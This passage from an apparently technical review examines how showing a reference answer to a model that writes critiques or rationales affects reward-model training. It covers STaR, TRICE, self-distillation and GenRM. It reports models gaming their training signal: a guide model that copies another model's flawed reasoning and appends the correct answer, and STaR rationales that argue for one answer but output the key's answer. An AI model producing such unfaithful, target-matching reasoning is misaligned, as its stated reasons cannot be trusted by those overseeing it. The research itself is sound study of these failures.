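Their remedy was to have the critic follow a set order. It first restates the correct answer and marks the original response as right or wrong, then explains the particular case, and finally draws a lesson for similar questions. In one example, the model had answered "Yes" when asked whether short-term treatment with proton pump inhibitors (drugs that reduce stomach acid) makes symptoms rebound. The critique starts with "No" and then gives medical reasons.

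Hassell and colleagues report that this order significantly reduced the problem, but they don't report by how much. Their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compares critiques with only the specific explanation, only the general lesson, or both. It doesn't test a critic that skips the restatement. Specific explanations mattered more than general lessons, which on their own gave the best accuracy in only one of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On a sorting task, the small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b reached 59.2% accuracy with specific explanations and 44.4% with general lessons.

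Another of their experiments suggests critics usually follow the answer they receive. The researchers flipped the correct answer, had the critic write a critique from the false one, and showed that critique to the answering model. On PubMed, a set of technical medical statements to mark true or false, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% with honest critiques to 0.4% with critiques written from flipped answers. On a task about citations between medical papers, its accuracy fell less, from 98.4% to 61.6%.

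These numbers depend on both how often the critic defends a false answer and how often the answering model accepts it. The critique also states the supposed answer, so the answering model could copy it without evaluating the reasons. Even so, a fall to nearly zero is hard to explain unless the critic almost always adopted the false answer.

Restating the answer first takes little extra computation and probably helps with the verdict, because it commits the model to an answer before it starts to explain. But the critique then contains the reference, which Yang and colleagues forbid their labelling model to mention, so developers would have to remove the opening before using the critique to train a reward model.

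### One right answer or many

A correct reference may be only one of several correct answers. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answered one reading of it, namely who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The response took the question to be about the characters and said that they have no names. The judge disregarded the reference and accepted the response. The verdict was wrong under the test's rules, but the response correctly answered a more obvious reading of the question.

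A judge that had followed the reference would have rejected a reasonable response. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measures how often such rejections happen when many answers are acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 310 machine-written summaries of news articles under four conditions. People had already marked each sentence in the summaries as accurate or not. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

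| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Accurate sentences marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article made it much more accurate, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision, the share of the judge's complaints that point at a real error. With both texts, the judge found 93% of the real errors, compared with 84% with the article alone, but it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many accurate sentences.

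The likely reason is that two good summaries of one article select different facts. When a sentence reports a fact that the reference summary leaves out, the judge calls it unsupported, even though the article supports it. This doesn't explain why the judge relied on the reference when it also had the article. The researchers suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this.

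The same judge benefited from the reference on questions with a single right answer. The gain from 0.645 to 0.919 mentioned earlier comes from 500 pairs of correct and false answers to such questions. When given the background knowledge needed to answer instead of the reference, the judge reached 0.852. With the reference, it wrongly rejected only 4.4% of correct answers, but this part of the gain is mechanical, so the researchers consider the false answers a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% of the false answers with the reference and 85.0% with the background knowledge.

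### How firm these results are

There is only weak evidence that a reference summary alone is worse than nothing. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the rise from 80% to 85% in wrongly marked sentences had a p-value of 0.133 under the main scoring method and 0.047 under a stricter one, with no correction for the study's many comparisons. The safer conclusion is that the reference summary alone did not help.

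Adding the reference to the article does much more damage. This happened in all three runs, with balanced accuracies of 0.618, 0.619 and 0.627, but all three used the same judge and the same summaries. A small language model decided which sentence each complaint referred to, and no person checked its decisions. The researchers also counted a complaint if it appeared in any of three readings by the judge, which inflates every figure in the table's last column.

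The researchers recorded their predictions about the summaries before running the relevant tests, but in a private repository that outsiders cannot check. They had already seen how the judge behaved with the reference alone when they predicted the effect of combining the two texts. The result on single-answer questions was exploratory, with no prediction beforehand, though two repeat runs gave almost the same score.

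### The judge's own answer as a reference

A judge that isn't shown a reference may compare answers against one of its own. On the single-answer questions, the judge without a reference or background knowledge wrongly rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers had expected the question to help. They think it led the judge to form its own answer and use that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.

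This judge was too harsh, whereas the blind judges in the previous section were mostly too lenient. The task may explain the difference, since a judge confident in its own answer to a short factual question can reject any answer that differs. An answer-blind labelling model may therefore fault an acceptable response for differing from its own answer, much as an answer-conditioned model may fault one for differing from the reference answer.

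### Critiques of open-ended responses

The summary result implies that a model labelling training data should not treat a sample response as the standard of correctness. For example, an article might report that a council voted on a budget and closed a road, while the reference summary covers only the budget. If the response under review also mentions the road, a labelling model that sees the reference but not the article could write that the response invents the closure.

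The verdict filter may not remove this critique. In open-ended tasks, the label usually records which of two responses people preferred. If they preferred the other summary because it was clearer, a critique that rejects this one for its "invented" road closure still matches the label. The reward model then learns to treat an accurate detail as an error because of a reference answer it never sees.

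Showing the labelling model the source material avoids this, provided it is the right material. In another test, on answers written from retrieved passages, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave the judge passages that belonged to a different question. False complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when the judge had the correct passages. (These counts also pool three readings.)

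Telling the judge what counts as an error also helped. On a sample of 166 such answers, an explicit list of requirements removed about 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer, more than any other change to the judge's prompt. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a point. Each figure comes from a single run with one judge, but they suggest that for open-ended tasks, a list of requirements, like Li and colleagues' list of points a sound critique should cover, is safer to give the judge than a model response.

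### Correct solutions by an unusual route

Maths problems usually have one final answer but many possible solutions. Suppose a response to the problem about Carol works in minutes: 240 + 120 + 90 = 450, and 90 / 450 = 20%. If the labelling model has only the final answer, the 20% matches and gives it no reason to object to the method. But if it has the worked solution, which is in hours, it may mark the correct total of 450 as wrong because the reference has 7.5.

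The labelling model will probably still judge the response correct because the final answer matches, so the filter keeps the critique despite its false complaint. The risk is greater when the final answer is wrong. If the response that works in minutes ends with "90 / 450 = 2%", the mistake is in the last step, but a labelling model that looks for the first difference from the reference may identify the choice of minutes as the error. The filter keeps this critique too, because the verdict "incorrect" is right.

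These examples extend the result on summaries to mathematics, which *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* did not test. If the extension holds, a full worked solution helps more than a final answer when the response follows the same method, and is more likely to mislead when it doesn't. Proofs are the hardest case, because they have no final answer to confirm that an unfamiliar method worked. For proofs, the labelling model needs to treat the reference as one possible proof and judge each step of the response on its own logic.

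## What does knowing the answer do to the explanation?

A labelling model can mark the response about Carol as wrong by comparing 12% with 20%, but it still has to write a reason. The practice of writing an explanation to fit a known conclusion predates critique training. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *STaR* to teach a model to solve problems, and they ran into several of the faults that now appear in critiques.

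### Try blind, then try again with a hint

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) starts with a language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, called rationales. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model attempts every question without the answer, writing a rationale and then its own answer.
2. For each question it gets wrong, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale.
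3. The researchers keep the rationales, hinted or not, that end in the correct answer.
4. They delete the hints, so that every example looks as if the model had reached the answer unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on these examples and use the result to start the next round.

The paper calls the hinted retry rationalization. Without it, the model trains only on questions it can already solve, and stops improving once it can't solve any new ones.

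Critique training uses the same filter and deletion as STaR. The main difference is that STaR gives the hint only after the model has failed without it, whereas an answer-conditioned labelling model is usually given the reference answer every time.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. CommonsenseQA, in the table below, has everyday questions with five answer options each.

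| Task | Accuracy without rationalization (%) | Accuracy with rationalization (%) | Share of training questions that came from hinted attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.5 |

With rationalization, the model answers about 45 more of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions correctly than it does without it. On GSM8K it solves only about 8 more of the 1,319 problems. Rationalization probably didn't cause even that small gain, because hinted attempts supplied almost none of the training data and the version with rationalization also trained for ten more rounds.

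Rationalization helped much more with addition. GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with rationalization raised this to 32%. Without rationalization, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

Addition suits the method because the model writes down each column's digit and carry, and a mistake in these nearly always produces a wrong total. The filter therefore checks the working as well as the answer, although Zelikman and colleagues note that this check is less reliable when the model has the hint. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, a model that picks an option at random passes the filter 20% of the time.

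### Right answers with poor reasons

Some of the CommonsenseQA rationales that passed the filter explained nothing. In a pattern the paper calls "question implies answer", the model restates the question as if it were an argument. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, it wrote that the answer must be something people get from learning about science, that learning about science increases knowledge, and that the answer is therefore "increased knowledge". For another question, about where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home, it wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree".

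The paper doesn't report how many of these rationales came from hinted attempts, so the hint may not have caused them. It did cause another fault in some runs, where the researchers left hinted examples in the training data and the model apparently learned that the final answer always matches the hint. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued for the airport and then answered "train station", which matched the answer key.

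Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the untrained model's. But this STaR model was trained without rationalization, so the result doesn't measure the quality of hinted explanations.

The paper ends with a warning that tasks where guesses often succeed, such as binary decisions, produce many poor rationales. The researchers call filtering these out an open problem. The warning applies directly to critiques, because the verdict on a single response is a binary decision.

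### Two ways to draw a critique

The difference between filtering blind critiques and prompting with the answer can be stated exactly. Let *x* be the question, *s* the response under review (*y* in the earlier formulas), *c* a critique and *v*\* the true verdict. An answer-blind model writes a critique with probability *p*(*c* | *x*, *s*) and then gives a verdict that depends on what it has written. The filter keeps the critique if the verdict is *v*\*. By Bayes' rule, the critiques that survive follow this distribution:

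$$p(c \mid x, s, v^*) = \frac{p(c \mid x, s)\; p(v^* \mid x, s, c)}{p(v^* \mid x, s)}$$

This is the posterior distribution of the model's critiques, given that the verdict is right. The first factor in the numerator favours critiques that the model would write without the answer, so the critiques that remain are reproducible, at least by the model that wrote them. The second factor favours critiques that lead to the right verdict. The denominator is the share of attempts that reach the right verdict.

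Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, explain why the posterior is a good source of training data. Their derivation concerns rationales for answers, but it carries over to critiques if the text of the critique settles the verdict:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v^* \mid x, s) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta(c \mid x, s, v^*)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x, s)\big]$$

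The left side is the change to the model's parameters θ that most quickly raises the probability of a right verdict. The right side is the average change from training on critiques drawn from the posterior. The two are equal, so a model that trains on its own filtered blind critiques directly learns to reach right verdicts. The equality is no longer exact when a different model writes the critiques.

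An answer-conditioned model draws from a different distribution, *q*(*c* | *x*, *s*, *a*), where *a* is the reference. Both distributions take the right result as given, but they differ because a language model given an answer continues the prompt in a way that resembles its training text, rather than applying Bayes' rule to its own blind critiques. People who know an answer write differently from people who are looking for it, so the model can easily write "this differs from the expected 20%", which it would almost never write blind. Its verdict can also come straight from *a*, so the critique doesn't have to lead to that verdict.

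Zelikman and colleagues noted that a model produces a different distribution of rationales when it is given the answer as a hint, and suggested that this distribution "may be a better search space for rationales". They may be right, because a model that can't see the answer could need thousands of attempts to find an error that the reference answer makes obvious.

### A model that learned to paste in the answer

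In principle, developers can correct for the difference by weighting each hinted text by the probability that the blind model would write it, divided by the probability that the hinted model would. Phan and colleagues tried this with a "guide", a second model that sees the answer and learns to approximate the posterior over rationales given that answer. Short rationales tended to receive higher weights, and in some runs both models ended up writing empty ones.

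Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide took another shortcut, writing almost exactly what the blind model would have written, including its mistakes, and adding the correct answer at the end. The researchers measured the difference between the two models with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In one run, it was 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over the whole rationale before the final answer, and 42.5 nats in the final answer itself.

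A labelling model that is only prompted has no such training, so it won't necessarily behave this way. But Tang and colleagues describe critiques that have the same structure, approving every step and then rejecting the result.

TRICE, the method Phan and colleagues settled on, uses the hint only to get started. It stores one hinted rationale for each question, then replaces it during training whenever the model reaches the correct answer in a blind attempt. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy and STaR 62.0%. On GSM8K, TRICE reached 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, but plain blind sampling with a filter reached 77.9%. STaR also takes only the model's most likely rationale for each question and trains on the same ones repeatedly, so the gaps between STaR and the other methods don't isolate the effect of the hint.

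### How often must the writer find the real reason?

The posterior also has a weakness, because it includes lucky guesses. A simple calculation shows how much better a writer that sees the answer must be to make up for losing the filter.

Suppose a blind writer finds the real reason for the verdict in a share *k* of cases, and then always gives the right verdict. In all other cases it makes up a reason and guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. The filter keeps *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of its critiques, which is (1 + *k*)/2. The unsound share of the critiques that survive is:

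$$\frac{(1-k)/2}{(1+k)/2} = \frac{1-k}{1+k}$$

Suppose that a conditioned writer always gives the right verdict. All its critiques pass the filter, so filtering can't raise the share that are sound. That share is how often the writer finds the real reason, and it must exceed 2*k*/(1 + *k*) to beat the blind writer's.

| Blind writer finds the real reason | Critiques that pass the filter | Unsound share of those | Conditioned writer must find the real reason in more than |
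|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 40% | 70% | 43% | 57% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% | 89% |

With *k* = 0.6, a quarter of the surviving critiques rest on a lucky guess, as in the earlier example. To do better, a conditioned writer has to find the real reason in more than 75% of cases, so seeing the answer must raise its success rate by more than 15 points. The required rise depends on *k* but never exceeds about 17 points.

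Qwen3-32B's verdicts became 17 points more accurate when it had a reference, but the reasons it gives for them may not improve as much, especially when the reference is only a final answer.

The calculation compares the share of sound critiques in each set, not the number. A conditioned writer that finds real reasons in 700 of 1,000 attempts falls short of 75%, but it still produces 100 more sound critiques than the blind writer, which produces 600. Developers with enough compute can close that gap by sampling more blind critiques, except on questions the blind writer never solves.

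The result also depends on how the blind judge guesses. Blind judges often lean towards approval, so suppose 80% of guesses are "correct". With *k* still at 0.6, the filter keeps 680 of 1,000 critiques of wrong responses, and 80 of these (12%) rest on a guess. For right responses it keeps 920, of which 320 (35%) rest on a guess. Those 320 do less harm, because a model that approves a sound step without really checking it has still written something true. On wrong responses, a conditioned writer now has to find the real reason more than 88% of the time to do better than the filtered blind critiques.

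The filter works better in STaR's own setting because a guess passes less often. With five options and *k* = 0.6, 12% of the rationales kept are unsound, compared with 25% for a binary verdict. If the answer is a number the model has to work out, a pure guess almost never passes. Methods that work well for collecting solutions can therefore let through many more bad explanations when developers use them to collect critiques.

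### What happens to the hard questions

The break-even point is lower on hard questions. Suppose a blind writer finds the real reason in 90% of 1,000 easy cases and 30% of 1,000 hard ones. The filter keeps 950 critiques of the easy cases, of which 5% are unsound, and 650 critiques of the hard cases, of which 54% are unsound. To be worth using, a conditioned writer has to find the real reason in about 95% of the easy cases but only 46% of the hard ones.

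Hard cases make up 41% of the critiques that survive filtering but only a quarter of the sound ones. Counting the surviving critiques would therefore make the set look fairly balanced and hide most of this problem.

When guesses rarely pass, the loss of hard questions is plainer. In the experiments of Phan and colleagues, STaR ended training without a rationale that reached the correct answer for 8% of the training questions in BIG-Bench Hard and 20% of those in GSM8K. For TRICE the figure was about 1% on both. The researchers trace this to STaR's objective, which is the probability of a correct answer, not its logarithm:

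$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *y* is the correct answer. Because of the factor *p* in front, a question the model solves 1% of the time has a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time.

Developers can respond to hard questions with more blind attempts or with a hint, and early results conflict on which is better. Zelikman and colleagues found that replacing rationalization with higher-randomness sampling consistently produced worse models, because more of the correct answers followed from bad reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Human Data*. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many blind solutions, keeps those with the correct answer, fine-tunes on them and repeats. They report that rationalization led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions",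 which reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

Differences in the models may explain the disagreement. GPT-J solved about 3% of GSM8K problems before training, whereas Singh and colleagues used the much more capable PaLM 2. If a model rarely finds the real reasoning, most of its correct answers to questions with few options are lucky guesses when it can't see the answer, so explanations written with the answer shown don't have to be very good to match the ones behind those guesses. As the model improves, its unaided correct answers become more trustworthy, and explanations written with the answer shown must be better to match them. Neither paper tested this explanation. If it is right, there is less reason to show the answer as labelling models improve, except on questions that remain hard for them.

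### Invalid, unfaithful and irreproducible critiques

The calculation treats every critique as either sound or unsound. But showing the model the answer can make its critique invalid, unfaithful or irreproducible, and a critique can have any one of these faults without the others.

A writer that is shown the correct answer may produce invalid critiques because the answer reveals that an error exists and the writer must name one. It may make a false claim, such as the complaint about Carol's recording time, or make true claims that support nothing, in the style of "question implies answer". Writers that don't see the answer also make false claims, but the filter removes their critiques when they wrongly report an error in a sound response.

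The critique about mixed units is valid, but it is unfaithful if the labelling model had already rejected the response because it answered 12 instead of 20. The reward model learns only from the critique's text, which would be the same if the labelling model had noticed the mixed units before comparing answers. In that sense, unfaithfulness does not harm the training data. STaR depends on this, since it trains a model on rationales that the model wrote with the answer as a hint, as if it had written them without one.

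Faithfulness matters because it is what allows the filter to test explanations. If a blind model's verdict follows from its critique, then a right verdict is some evidence that the critique is sound. If the verdict came from the reference, the model would have got it right whatever it wrote, so the match with the label provides no evidence about the explanation. (A blind model may also settle on a verdict first and justify it afterwards, and then the evidence is just as weak.)

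A critique can also be valid and faithful but irreproducible. Suppose the labelling model writes, "Editing should come to 20% of the total, so the last step is wrong." This is true, it supports the verdict, and it may be why the model rejected the response. But the critique doesn't show where the 20% comes from, so a reward model that learns to write this way has to make up an expected value for each new problem.

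Reproducibility also depends on which model has to reproduce the critique. A strong model could find a subtle gap in a proof that the small reward model training on its critique could not find unaided. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, borrow a test from robotics that counts extra information in training as safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will observe in use. For example, a driving program that could see the exact layout of the road successfully taught another that had only a camera, because the camera image contains the layout. When the teacher acts on something the student cannot observe, the student learns a poor policy, a problem researchers call the imitation gap.

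Banning any mention of the reference, as Yang and colleagues do, hides this fault without removing it. Measurements of leakage can miss the fault too. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counts how many of a trained model's outputs reveal information that only its teacher had, and finds no increase during training. But a model can learn to write as if it had the information without revealing it.

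### Explanations without hesitation

An explanation's style, as well as its facts, can be impossible to reproduce without the answer. Someone who has the answer can write directly towards it, without the attempts, doubts and backtracking of someone who still has to find it. In 2026 several groups measured this difference in models that solve maths problems.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually failed. They varied what the prompt contained besides the problem and counted how often the model used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

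| Added to the problem | Score | Length (tokens) | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution, final write-up only | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution the model had written with a full one in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with all the thinking behind it | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter text contains fewer such words, but their rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens with no solution to about 5 with the full solution.

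The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions that it had written unaided, and separately on 800 correct solutions that it had written while shown the full solution. Training on the second set closely parallels training on answer-conditioned critiques. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%. Training on the unaided solutions lowered this slightly, to 51.0%, and training on the guided ones lowered it to 20.2%. On MATH500, a set of somewhat easier problems, the corresponding scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. A filter on final answers would have passed every example in both training sets.

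The guided solutions were also about six times shorter, so the lack of hesitation may not have caused the damage. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised the model for using the ten uncertainty words during ordinary reinforcement learning, without providing a solution. Its answers became less accurate, though the harm was smaller than with a teacher that knew the solution. This supports their explanation, but the penalty also made the answers shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of hesitation from that of length.

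### Teachers that score instead of write

Most of the related studies use on-policy self-distillation. The model attempts a problem, and a copy of it that is given the solution scores the attempt token by token. Training then moves the model towards the copy's preferences. These preferences have the same bias, even though the copy writes nothing. According to Robert and Qader, the copy favours words that follow from the solution and penalises words of deliberation, which a model given the answer no longer needs.

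*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that the informed copy gives lower scores to words of self-correction, even when they lead to the correct answer. The more of the solution it sees, the fewer points remain at which the reasoning could change direction. This happens in models that think at length before answering, but hardly at all in models that answer directly. Robert and Qader report from the same work that training lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, but that accuracy stayed close to its starting level when the copy saw only the final answer.

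Average accuracy can hide the loss. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on its usual approach but worse at finding other ones. A similar loss could hurt a reward model like GenRM, which averages over 32 critiques, because averaging corrects fewer mistakes if the model looks for an error in the same place in every critique.

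Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, complicate this account. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own short, direct answers, and varied the reference given to the scoring copy. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with the right answer, 3.1 with a polished solution, and 2.4 with a complete record of someone's reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from the method rather than the reference, and the extra benefit of the polished solution lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also finds that training can succeed when the copy is given a worked solution to a different problem.

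When the model trained on long attempts that included thinking instead, the same references hurt its performance. But the scoring copy discouraged words of correction in both cases, so that alone can't explain why only one kind of training helped. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues relaxed the training pressure on those words, the model used them about as often as before. Losing these expressions of hesitation probably caused part of the damage, but how much is uncertain.

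Reversing the training doesn't help either. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) tried pushing a model away from its informed copy. The model briefly did better than before training, then became wordy and stopped reasoning well.

### From solutions to critiques

These studies trained models to solve problems, not to judge responses, so their numbers don't transfer directly, though the mechanism probably does. A model writing a conditioned critique of the response about Carol can go straight to the last step and point out that it mixes minutes with hours. A model writing a blind critique has to check the recording time, then the total, then the division, and perhaps consider why 90 is so much larger than the other numbers. A reward model trained only on conditioned critiques gets few examples of how to search for errors, which it has to do for every new response.

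Showing the correct answer may also make the reward model overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) points out that an informed teacher always has more evidence than the model will have in use. A labelling model that sees the reference answer can be certain about nearly every verdict, and a reward model that imitates its tone may become just as certain without the same evidence. This would distort the reward model's scores, because a generative reward model's score is its probability of answering "Yes".

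Two findings suggest the harm may often be milder than in the worst results above. Kim and colleagues found that informed training can work well when the tasks are narrow. It raised accuracy on chemistry questions from only six problem types, and on small sets of maths problems it quickly improved training scores while making answers up to eight times shorter. A reward model for one fixed kind of task might benefit in the same way, but one that judges varied responses probably wouldn't.

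The form of the reference also matters. The steep fall on AIME followed training on text whose writer could see a full record of someone's thinking. Labelling models usually see only a final answer or a polished solution, and in the same study, showing a polished write-up reduced uncertainty words by only about an eighth. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared full solutions, bare answers and more abstract hints, such as a named strategy, and found that the best choice varied with the task and the size of the model being trained.

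## Do reward models learn more from critiques written with the answer in view?

Showing a labelling model the correct answer makes its verdicts more accurate, but it can also make its explanations less sound or harder to imitate, so only an experiment can show whether the reward model gains overall. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on critiques written with a reference solution in the prompt and, separately, on critiques written without one. On GSM8K, the first verifier scored 91.7% and the second scored 87.8%.

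Both figures are the percentage of test problems for which the verifier's top choice was right in best-of-N selection among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers tried between one and 16 solutions per problem and don't state which number they used for these figures, but it is very probably 16.

### How much are 3.9 points worth?

A single attempt by Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Choosing among its solutions with a verifier trained on critiques written without the reference answer raised accuracy by 14.8 points. Training the verifier on critiques written with the answer in view added another 3.9 points, or about 50 problems. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't require the reference answer.

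The gain looks larger when measured by failures. The share of unsolved problems fell by about a third, from 12.2% to 8.3%, and no verifier could have found a correct answer to the problems for which every sampled solution was wrong. The reference also seems to have helped more than a better base model did. It added 3.9 points, while the same method with Gemma 2 9B reached 93.4%, 1.7 points above the 7B result.

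Random variation in the test problems is unlikely to explain the gap. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages would be about 1.2 points if the verifiers had been tested on separate problems, and it should be smaller here because both chose from the same solutions. But fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give different results, and Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for each kind of critique.

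### From a critique to a score

GenRM learns to solve problems as well as to check solutions. Its training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}})$$

Here 𝓛<sub>SFT</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model gives each next word of the training text a higher probability. The first dataset contains critiques with their verdicts, and the second contains correct solutions. The weight λ was 1/4 for GSM8K. Adding solutions improved verification on every task that Zhang and colleagues tried, but adding too many made verification worse.

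This second part of the loss may help the verifier work without the reference. The verifier can reproduce a critique that compares a step with the correct working only if it can produce that working itself, which it learns to do by practising on problems. The experiment with and without references probably included this practice in both cases, since it was the default. A verifier trained on critiques alone might gain less from those written with the answer in view.

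By default, GenRM's score is the average probability of a "Yes" across 32 critiques. The paper calls this majority voting, although the method doesn't count votes. The score of 0.25 for Carol's song-writing problem, for example, could come from eight critiques that approve the solution and 24 that reject it, all with near certainty. If both verifiers in the comparison used the default, the 3.9-point gap remained after this averaging, so the blind-trained verifier's extra mistakes must recur across many of its critiques.

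### Results that don't depend on the reference

The paper's best-known gains are much larger than 3.9 points, but they come from the whole method. The table compares a single attempt at each problem with the solution GenRM picks from 16 candidates on GSM8K or 32 on the other tasks.

| Task | One attempt | GenRM's choice | Source of the training critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two word-list tasks | 5.0% | 45.3% | A computer program |
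| GSM8K | 73.0% | 93.4% | Gemini 1.0 Pro, with a reference |
| MATH500 | 28.0% | 44.6% | The GSM8K critiques |

The word-list tasks in the first row did not use a reference. They ask a model to join the last letters of some words or to sort words alphabetically, and a program can check each step without error. The program's critiques are questions, such as whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob", each with the right answer. Verifiers trained on these perfect critiques came close to the best possible choice among the solutions. This suggests that accurate critiques are useful, but it can't show whether a reference makes a language model's critiques accurate enough.

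On GSM8K, most of the 20-point gain came from using a reasonably good verifier to choose among 16 solutions. Voting over many critiques and practice at solving problems also contributed.

It is harder to tell how much the reference solutions contributed to the MATH500 result, because Zhang and colleagues don't report a verifier trained on critiques written without them for this test. Their verifier trained only on grade-school problems, but on MATH500's competition problems it matched the best result of a number-only verifier while using 6.4 times fewer solutions. Showing the critique writer the reference solution might help more on MATH500 than on GSM8K. It might also help less, because a verifier that learned to compare each step with the correct working has to produce that working for much harder problems.

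Another comparison is indirectly relevant to the effect of the reference. The fine-tuned Gemma verifiers outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro, the more capable model that wrote their training critiques, when Gemini judged the same solutions with 32 votes and no reference. The verifiers can surpass Gemini because their training data contains information that Gemini lacks at test time. Some of that information comes from the reference and some from the verdict filter, which would also add information to blind critiques.

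### Other differences between the two training sets

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3.9-point difference to sounder explanations, and conclude that language models find errors more easily when they have a solution to compare against. But the two training sets may also have differed in size, coverage and format, which could have contributed to the difference.

They don't report how many critiques each set contained, or whether they filtered the blind set by verdict. Filtering usually removes more blind critiques, so the blind-trained verifier may simply have had less to learn from. The amount of data matters in this method. When the researchers trained Gemma-7B on one, two or four critiques of each solution, its best-of-16 result rose each time, on a chart whose scale runs from 85% to 89%. The whole rise was therefore about four points at most, which is similar to the gain from the reference.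 (For this test the verifier wrote only one critique per solution, so its scores were lower than with 32.)

The researchers suspect that several critiques of one solution help because their errors differ, which keeps the verifier from learning any single error too well. If so, developers who can't obtain reference answers could recover part of the gain by sampling more blind critiques.

The two sets of critiques could also cover different problems, since filtered blind critiques over-represent those the labelling model can solve. The answer-conditioned set has a milder version of this limit because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the reference solutions, so a problem it never solved in 50 attempts would have had no reference.

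The third difference is the prompt. For blind critiques, Zhang and colleagues describe a plain instruction to verify the solution step by step. Critiques written from the "Expected Answer" prompt often set the expected working beside each step of the solution. This layout helps with checking arithmetic whether or not the writer has seen the answer. A fairer blind prompt would ask the labelling model to solve the problem first and then compare its own working with the solution. In 2023, GPT-4 graded maths better when Zheng and colleagues gave it an answer it had written separately, so this change alone might close part of the gap.

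Two features of the experiment also favored showing the reference. First, Gemini 1.0 Pro was judging its own mistakes, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. Second, the reference also came from a model, so it probably resembled the solution under review in method and wording. That would make the two easy to compare and make the judge less likely to fault a correct but unusual approach.

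### A verifier that writes its own reference

The trained verifier tends to write an "Expected Answer" in its critiques, even though it was never given one. Zhang and colleagues report that this habit can help when a first check finds nothing wrong. At the end of its critique, the verifier tends to judge whether the final answer looks right, and if it doesn't, the verifier tries the problem again a different way. Zhang and colleagues trace the habit to the format of the prompt that produced the training critiques.

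One of their examples is a problem about the 20th anniversary of Digimon. John was twice as old as Jim when Digimon came out, and John is now 28. The solution under review uses *x* for Jim's age at the time and 2*x* for John's. It then subtracts 20 years instead of adding them, which gives 2*x* − 20 = 28. This leads to *x* = 24 and a final answer of 44 for Jim's current age.

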